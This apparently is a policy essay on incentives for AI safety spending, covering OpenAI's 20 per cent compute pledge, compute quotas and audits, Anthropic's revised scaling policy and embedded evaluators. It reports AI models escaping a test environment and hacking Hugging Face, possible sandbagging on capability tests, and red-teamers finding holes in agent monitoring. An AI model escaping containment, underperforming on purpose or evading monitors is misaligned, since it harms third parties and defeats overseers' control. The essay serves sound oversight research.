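Experimental evidence on such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

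The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. Participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. In analyses planned after the results were in, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The first pattern held up across the statistical models, but the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when the harm would fall on strangers.

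### Start-ups for which falling behind is the nearer threat

A company can fail because a disaster leaves it with debts it can't pay, or because it doesn't earn enough. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout uses, showed that how careful a company is depends in part on which of these threats is more pressing.

Suppose a start-up has a 30 per cent chance of running out of money before its next funding round. Spending $100 million on safety would raise that to 33 per cent and lower the chance of a ruinous disaster by one percentage point. Owners who cared only about the company's survival would refuse. A profitable company with decades of earnings ahead is unlikely to run out of money, so a disaster may be the main threat to its future, and it may take more care than its present assets alone would justify.

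Trout places many AI start-ups in the first group. They were making large losses in 2025, and investors who had paid for rapid growth might not fund a company that stalled. Evidence from other industries offers some support, since firms with thin profit margins tend to have less safe products or more injuries at work. But such firms also have less money for everything, which could explain the pattern even if they never decided to gamble on safety.

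This mechanism should weaken as a start-up becomes profitable, but the externality remains, because even a rich company has little financial reason to prevent damage it will never pay for.

### Managers' horizons and disasters that never happen

The people who set the budget may have less at stake than the company does. If a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and the executive responsible stays for four years, there is about an 8 per cent chance that it happens during that time. If the executive's bonus depends on growth, spending on prevention reduces the bonus now, while the benefit will most likely go to a successor.

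Trout cites research in which managers often resisted safety spending that reduced profits. They were not necessarily wrong, because some precautions cost more than they are worth. John Downer's *Rational Accidents*, which Trout also cites, gives a stronger reason for concern. Managers hold their posts for only a few years and investors look at quarterly earnings, so companies struggle to hold anyone accountable for preventing very rare accidents. This argument holds however companies pay their managers, though a bonus for growth would make the problem worse.

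Oversight units struggle to prove that they have prevented anything, especially when disasters are rare. If 100 companies each faced a 2 per cent chance of disaster, an average of 98 would avoid one. If they all paid for the $100 million safety project, which would halve the risk, the average would rise to 99. Spending the same money on capability might produce a higher test score or more subscribers within months.

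People also judge very small risks poorly. They often treat these risks as zero, or accept that the average company is at risk but think their own is safer. They also judge likelihood by how easily they can recall an example, which is a problem in an industry that hasn't yet had a catastrophe. Trout thinks founders of technology start-ups are especially prone to optimism, and that a race makes this worse because the fastest company is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout sees a role for insurers because their business includes estimating rare losses.

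### Safety that customers pay for

Companies do spend on safety when customers notice the difference. A chatbot that invents facts annoys its users, and banks hesitate to rely on it for important work. Whoever solved the problem would win business from competitors, so developers have good reason to work on it without a new law.

Trout separates accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm outsiders, and small, frequent accidents from large, rare ones. The AI examples look like this:

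| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from a chatbot | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work |
| Large and rare | A coding agent adds a fault that shuts down a widely used platform | A model escapes during testing and commits major cybercrimes |

Customers can punish a company for the accidents in the left-hand column by going elsewhere. If rival products are much alike, companies may even spend too much on safety to win customers from one another. This pressure works only if buyers can judge the risk. Anyone can look up how often a chatbot makes things up, but a business may find it very hard to foresee what will happen when it builds a model into all its systems. If a model escapes, the victims may never have been customers, and there may be no earlier accidents to warn anyone. Trout expects companies'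 care to fall furthest short of what would be best for society in such cases.

A survey of machine-learning researchers offers some support. About 70 per cent said AI safety research should have higher priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased AI decisions, a similar proportion agreed, but fewer chose "much more" priority. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. The evidence is weak because the survey records researchers' opinions, and a small change in wording can affect the answers.

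*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines the more favourable case, in which one provider supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays the penalty. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides whether to pay for more safety training, and competes with the others for customers.

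An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can sell more and take business from its rivals. Each agency has reason to spend money on winning customers from the others, although the group gains nothing when a customer switches. Together they therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that each values a cost saving about 2.3 times as much as the industry would.

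Agencies can invest more in safety than maximises profit without investing too much. With the same five agencies, the formulas put safety investment slightly below the level that would be best for the agencies, the provider and consumers together. The agencies exceed that level only when competition is more intense. The comparison doesn't directly count the harm consumers suffer from accidents, so the best level could be higher.

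The provider's safety training benefits every agency at once, but the provider gets back only part of that benefit through its fees. If it charges a flat subscription and has the same bargaining power as the agencies, it gets half. The agencies might all be better off paying it to do more, but they don't because each negotiates separately. The provider may therefore invest too little even though every agency wants a safer model. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard can raise investment, but a standard that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market.

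Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The model assumes that accidents become predictably less frequent as developers add safety data, and that the agencies bear their cost. Those assumptions are reasonable for bad advice about a booking, but not for a rare disaster with no track record whose victims have never dealt with the agency or the provider.

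## Fixed shares of compute: OpenAI's 20 percent pledge and its successors

A company that expects safety research to lose out in ordinary budget rounds can promise it a fixed share of compute in advance. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team to research how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later.

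### How the team lost its compute

After the pledge, OpenAI's leaders still set each team's compute every quarter, and researchers who needed more in between had to ask for it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team, who said that it never received close to 20 per cent and that the leadership routinely refused its requests for more. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

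The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning in May 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which confirms the shortage but not its size. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

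In November 2023 Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never went back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's problems with compute became worse after that. If they are right, the team's compute depended more on his standing in the company than on a public promise. Another source said the problems had been there from the start, which would mean that even his standing hadn't been enough to secure the compute.

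Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike that safety work had to keep up with each new model, which required rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn reads their reply as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones.

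Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reports OpenAI's explanation that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them isolated. One argument for the shift is that safety researchers who work beside the people training a model may learn of its faults sooner. But a separate team's compute budget can be totalled, and after the reorganisation it was harder to tell which chips counted towards the pledge.

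### OpenAI's later account

Five US senators, including Brian Schatz, wrote to Altman that summer to ask whether OpenAI would honour the 20 per cent pledge. In the letter, which Schatz's office published, they asked what steps OpenAI was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not. Because OpenAI answered yes, it did not have to give a figure.

BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the company would keep its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI added that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company rather than those of a single team. According to NDTV, Altman posted the next day that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 per cent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts "across the entire company".

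The original announcement partly supports this. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its main research bet but said it expected many teams to contribute, so compute that other teams used for controlling superintelligence could fairly count toward the pledge. But it also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting that existing work would have let OpenAI meet part of the pledge without reallocating any compute.

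According to Tech Brew, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, found that the team had received only around 1 to 2 per cent instead of the pledged 20, and on the oldest hardware. Older chips do less work per hour, so the team's share of computation may have been smaller than its share of chips.

Altman told the magazine that his outlook didn't fit well with much of traditional AI safety, according to Tech Brew. He added that OpenAI would continue with "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The 1 to 2 per cent figure and OpenAI's account could both be true, because the figure covers one team and the account covers the whole company. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the company-wide figure needed to check this.

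### What the wording allowed

OpenAI never announced how much compute it had "secured to date", or whether that included chips it had ordered but not yet received. It set no amount for any particular year. One of Kahn's sources said even the team didn't know whether to expect 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

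These readings lead to very different budgets. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips when it makes the promise and doubles its stock every year. The last three columns show the share of all the company's chips by then that safety research would get.

| Year | Total chips | 20% of the original stock every year | 5% every year | 1% for three years, then 17% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100,000 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
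| 2 | 200,000 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400,000 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 800,000 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, safety research would receive 5.3 per cent of the company's compute over the four years, compared with 1.3 per cent under the other two readings.

OpenAI grew faster than this. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's compute drew 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which was about 7 per cent of the total in 2024 and 2 per cent in 2025. Newer chips also do more computation with the same power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew around fourfold a year, which would reduce a fixed amount of compute from 20 per cent of the total to 5 per cent after one year and 1.25 per cent after two.

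So by 2025 OpenAI could have kept the most generous version of its promise with 1 to 2 per cent of its compute. The New Yorker gives a similar figure, but for a team that closed in May 2024, when a fifth of the 2023 stock was still a much larger share of OpenAI's compute, so the later growth doesn't excuse it. Altman's August 2024 post left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, it promised a fifth of everything OpenAI had, which in 2025 would have been about 0.38 gigawatts instead of 0.04.

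The pledge covers four years, ending in July 2027. Until then, OpenAI can say that most of the compute is still to come, and no outsider has the records to contradict it. The people who made the pledge also interpreted it, measured compliance with it and decided on each request for chips.

### Audited disclosure and a cap on capability research

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published a proposal for logging and classifying compute, meant to make such a promise checkable. A company would publish its compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with different types of chips converted into a common unit, and a third-party auditor would verify it. Each report would include the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

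The company would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capability research. It would pick them at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute classified this way was really going to capability research, the sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If a fiftieth was, the chance would be about 45 per cent. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

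A company could still cheat by doing capability work on outside compute that its logs don't cover, or by classifying capability research as something else. Executives could also lie, and employees could hide workloads from them. Dean and Larsen point out that the first two methods don't require anyone to lie outright, so they want companies to state explicitly that they use neither. They would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures, where a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have a reason to check it.

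The second half of their plan caps capability research. In their invented example, a company reduces capability work from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute. Serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, misuse classifiers from 4 to 11 per cent, and research that doesn't advance capabilities also from 4 to 11 per cent. About 70 per cent of the compute taken from capability work therefore goes to serving customers. Safety's share of research still rises from about 6 to 37 per cent, mostly because capability research shrinks.

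Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay AI's rapid self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. They published quickly and say they aren't very confident in any single detail.

### Minimum shares for safety

The AI Futures Project, which published Dean and Larsen's plan, had suggested minimum shares earlier in the year in *How to pace the US frontier*. Under one option, the US government would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research. Because the percentages apply to all the compute a company has at the time, growth wouldn't dilute them as it diluted OpenAI's pledge.

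A minimum share can also depend on how capable AI has become. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a little-noticed pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that 25 per cent of compute go to safety once AI reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives AI models a single capability score. The share would rise from there. The 25 per cent figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost.

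The trigger comes from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. If the danger doubles every 5 points, AI reaches the scale of Chernobyl after about seven doublings, at a score between 203 and 208.

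ptd calls the doubling rule heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear comparison is loose too, since a share of construction costs says little about how many chips safety research can use well. The trigger would also come late. Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace it would take about two and a half years to get from 169 to 205, and only four more months to reach 210, where the AI Futures Project's model expects AI to outperform top human experts. ptd accepts that 25 per cent at that stage is far too little and defends it as something companies might agree to, which could set a precedent for stronger rules.

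Fixing the trigger in advance corrects one fault of OpenAI's pledge, because the company can't keep postponing the date by itself. But it could still try to lower its measured score. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might train models to underperform on tests, and suggests that auditors look for signs of this. IFP, a think tank, also favours acting at a threshold. Under its proposal, once automated AI research posed severe risks, companies would have an incentive to move resources from dangerous activities to uses such as serving customers and building new applications.

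### Should customers or capability research give up the compute?

A minimum safety share doesn't determine whether the extra chips come from capability research or from serving customers. Gan models a laboratory that starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety and 45 per cent serving customers. Safety therefore gets about 9 per cent of research compute, somewhat above the 6 per cent that Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes. Gan assumes, as for racing laboratories, that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The regulator in the model wants to lower that chance without depriving customers of more than 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff.

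Suppose customers give up the compute. Gan assumes that the value of their services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so a cut from 45 to 35.2 per cent of the total costs them 11.5 per cent of the value. The safety share can then rise from 5 to 14.8 per cent. Safety research has diminishing returns too. If s is the safety share, its speed compared with the starting speed is

y(s) = ½ + ½√(s / 5%)

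Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Nearly tripling that share therefore speeds up learning by only 36 per cent. The increase still lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent, because knowledge accumulates and reduces the danger at every later stage.

Doing more of the safety work early lowers the chance further. If the laboratory starts by giving safety more than a third of its compute and returns to 5 per cent halfway through the growth in capability, the chance falls to the 51 per cent mentioned earlier, with the same loss to customers. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger ahead, and customers lose less while the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. OpenAI's pledge allowed the opposite schedule, because it let the company leave most of the compute to the final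 year.

Taking a percentage point of compute from capability research rather than from customers delays the end of the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days. The extra time for safety work means this reduces the danger 25 per cent more than taking the point from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it finishes. Which source involves the smaller sacrifice depends on how many of those chips customers can use.

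| Share of compute customers can use after the takeoff | Danger removed per unit of services lost, if customers give up compute | The same, if capability research gives it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

The two sources are equally good when customers can use 63.5 per cent. Above that, the compute should come from customers, and below it, from capability research as well.

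This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, slowing it causes so little delay that it should give up the compute for extra safety work, however much customers can use. Anthropic's registration statement, which it filed to list its shares, implies that at least 62 per cent of its compute spending in 2025, and at least 73 per cent in the first half of 2026, went on uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes from the later figure that compute for extra safety work at Anthropic should come from capability research. But both figures include free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent.

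How to value customers' services matters even more. If the value of extra compute to customers falls faster than the square root implies, capability research may have to pay in every case. If it falls more slowly, customers may have to pay even when they could never use the released chips. Gan treats this as a choice about valuation and doesn't claim to have estimated it.

At the 11.5 per cent limit, the source makes little difference to the final risk. Letting the regulator also cut capability research improves the best result by less than one percentage point. The gain is large only if society accepts much larger service losses. At a 69 per cent limit, it is about 9 percentage points if customers can use all the released chips and almost 16 if they can use none.

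Gan also assumed the starting shares of compute. The model covers a single laboratory with no aims of its own, and the regulator can see how the laboratory uses its compute and enforce the rule. Senators who wrote to OpenAI could not see how it used its compute or enforce such a rule.

Gan also tests what happens when a regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. In 10 of the 13 versions of the model, safety work doesn't advance capability, and the regulator's rule does almost as well as one chosen with full knowledge. In the other three, safety work does advance capability, and the rule can leave the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary, even if customers can use all the released chips. In this model, a regulator gains more from learning how much safety work speeds up capability than from learning how productive that work is.

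### Relabelling

The main objection to a quota is that it rewards companies for relabelling other work as safety. A laboratory that must spend 25 per cent of its compute on safety could count a project to make its coding agent more reliable, perhaps sincerely, even though it would have done that work anyway. The category can also widen after the pledge is made, as OpenAI's did when it moved from superintelligence to safety work in general.

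One reply is to define capability research broadly, as the earlier definition of "capabilities activities" does. Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little as long as work outside the cap can't do much to improve capabilities. The AI Futures Project is less hopeful about drawing the line for a minimum safety share. It expects most research to mix safety and capability work, and the company will always know more about a project than the regulator does.

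Its answer is to make companies publish the results and nearly all the code from the compute they count as safety research. Suppose an experiment costs $10 million and would give a company a $30 million advantage if it stayed secret, but only $4 million if rivals could use it too. Publishing would turn a $20 million gain into a $6 million loss. The auditor then only has to check that the company published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose.

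The incentive is weaker once a quota is in force. If the company must spend the $10 million on published research anyway, it may still prefer the experiment worth $4 million to a safety project that earns it nothing. The AI Futures Project allows for some leakage. It projects that the 25 per cent of compute for safety would advance capability as much as another 5 per cent would, in effect doubling the 5 per cent that the company openly keeps for capability research.

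Publication can also make safety research less useful, because researchers may avoid testing the company's newest methods, whose dangers matter most, if they then have to reveal them. The AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions, for instance for code that reveals a model's design, while making sure that companies still disclosed any capability advance. It would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capability research, and raise it only if the published work was mostly about safety. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits, which have much less reason to use it to improve the donor's next model.

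## Safety frameworks and resident evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under a safety framework, a company promises not to release a model, or not to train it further, until certain safeguards exist. The company therefore has to fund those safeguards if it wants to sell the model, but the framework doesn't reserve any compute for safety.

Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $200 million a month, but tests show the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company's framework forbids release until filters can block such requests, and the filters will cost $30 million and take three months. In an ordinary budget round, the safety team would have to argue that the filters deserve the $30 million more than the next model does. Under the framework, each month of delay costs the company $200 million, so the sales department will want the safety team to get another $50 million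 for chips and staff if that would finish the filters a month sooner.

But the company can also start selling sooner by deciding that the model isn't dangerous enough to need the filters, accepting weaker filters, or rewriting the framework. These options cost almost nothing, and the company's own leaders choose among them.

Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Anthropic's policy matched higher levels of capability with stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Announcing the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed the company to develop stronger safeguards. Its main example is the third safety level, which chiefly guards against people with modest resources and expertise who want to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet that level,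 Anthropic developed classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and it activated the level's protections in May 2025.

Anthropic is judging its own policy here, and it gives no figure for the cost. Its published safety share of 6 per cent doesn't show the cost either, because it excludes the compute used to run the classifiers.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The 2023 policy could require Anthropic to stop training models as well as selling them. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Version 3.0 of the policy,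 which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained this commitment.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with real materials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and US politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that called the security needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

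According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision also reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the race described earlier, and Anthropic's original promise did not depend on what rivals did.

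The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress toward them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a long commentary on the change, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some of them said that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business.

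The person who led the revision replied to such criticism in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepting that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The post also says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and that its author had pushed for the change for about a year.

Distortion is a serious concern because if a rule requires a particular safeguard, the safety team has to build it even when the same chips would be more useful elsewhere. Anthropic could also have nominally kept its promise by defining the later levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it says it refused to do so.

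However, the change weakens the case for the safety budget. A team that needed chips to meet the old standard could say that the next model would have to wait without them, whereas a team working towards a roadmap goal can only say that Anthropic will have to give itself a worse grade. The old rule had its clearest effect at the third level, which Anthropic says it met at reasonable cost. The company then rewrote the rule before reaching the levels where compliance might have been very expensive. Anthropic's published version history shows three more revisions to the policy by 26 May.

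### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

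A second warning came from tests of Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both events as reasons for the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) accordingly describes a pause in some aspects of training.

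OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. In Gan's model, a racing laboratory loses 2.75 per cent of the value at stake for each month of delay, so two weeks would lose it a little over 1 per cent. That estimate is probably too high for the pause, because only part of the training stopped, but it doesn't include the delay to OpenAI's largest planned run, which was still on hold.

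Some burdens were permanent, including the compute used for the new monitoring and the requirement to run riskier work in more isolated systems. While OpenAI was moving its research into those systems, it gave safety and alignment projects priority over capability teams, at least for a place there.

OpenAI also changed how it handles uncertain cases, so that the safety team doesn't have to prove something is dangerous before work stops. If the monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

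The framework explains only part of this. OpenAI imposed its first restrictions straight after the break-out, before it had reached its conclusion about Astra. Its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest, and the framework hadn't led it to monitor every training run in which models used tools. After 7 August, the Critical threshold led OpenAI to monitor all use of Astra with tools and to require its strictest security for work involving the model.

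It is harder to tell how much publicity contributed. The victim was another company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the incident secret, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of the leading laboratories after several escapes. The order of events suggests that the incident started the slowdown and the framework then extended it. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework just as its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds. According to Axios, most of the framework dates from 2023.

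In September OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because researchers had raised safety concerns. The Stochastic Parrot's *OpenAI Canceled a Model That Didn't Quite Meet Its Own Bar* (2026) found that the 15 outlets it compared agreed on the facts. The cancellation is a clearer example than the pause of safety concerns costing a company revenue, because customers could have been using the model within weeks.

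More spending on safeguards doesn't guarantee that they work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reported in October that one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, as had a similar test at Anthropic in March.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

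Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold takes more judgement than checking whether a filter works, because researchers have to estimate how fast they would have progressed without AI.

Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR criticised the survey's small sample and broad questions, and noted that people in its earlier studies had judged such effects poorly. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

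In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

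METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended registration statement for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Anthropic therefore didn't concede METR's point about July, which METR had made only five days earlier. The timing suggests that METR's work may have influenced the statement, but Anthropic may have been preparing it anyway.

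Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop training, because it had given up that commitment in February. The 2023 policy would have required it to pause if it lacked the safeguards for the next level. In November the main consequence was disclosure. The statement did at least appear in a securities filing, which carries the kind of liability Dean and Larsen want for reports on compute.

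### Evaluators inside the companies

METR could compare the private and public reports only because Anthropic had given it access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI on 12 September.

By mid-October six METR employees had desks and equipment at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they could use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. The next month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

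| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may redact | Who may publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but gets free use of its AI | Anthropic, within set categories that it interprets itself | METR, without an Anthropic veto |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | No agreed standard yet | No agreed standard yet |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Less clear | OpenAI, for confidential information | The assessors, though OpenAI can ask them to wait |

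METR can afford to work without fees because it has other funders. In August it reported that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share comes to about $200 million a year, which is half a per cent of its annualised compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 but a large sum for an evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavourable report could therefore upset a supplier as well as a client. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better but that neither exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could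 support embedded evaluators.

### What METR could publish

METR's first assessment under high access, the work behind its November publications, shows what these terms mean in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly half a year of one person's work. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

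They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. In their main measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

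Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and explained that it was removing confidential details that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

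Anthropic's reason is plausible. If rivals learned how it was speeding up its research, they might speed up too, and everyone would have less time for safety work. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. Readers can't see the evidence that persuaded METR, so they have to trust its judgement. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

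In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. That report dealt with the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes, whereas the November assessment dealt with the speed of research, where the best evidence is also the most valuable to competitors. Deeper access may therefore help evaluators reach better conclusions but leave them able to publish less of the supporting evidence.

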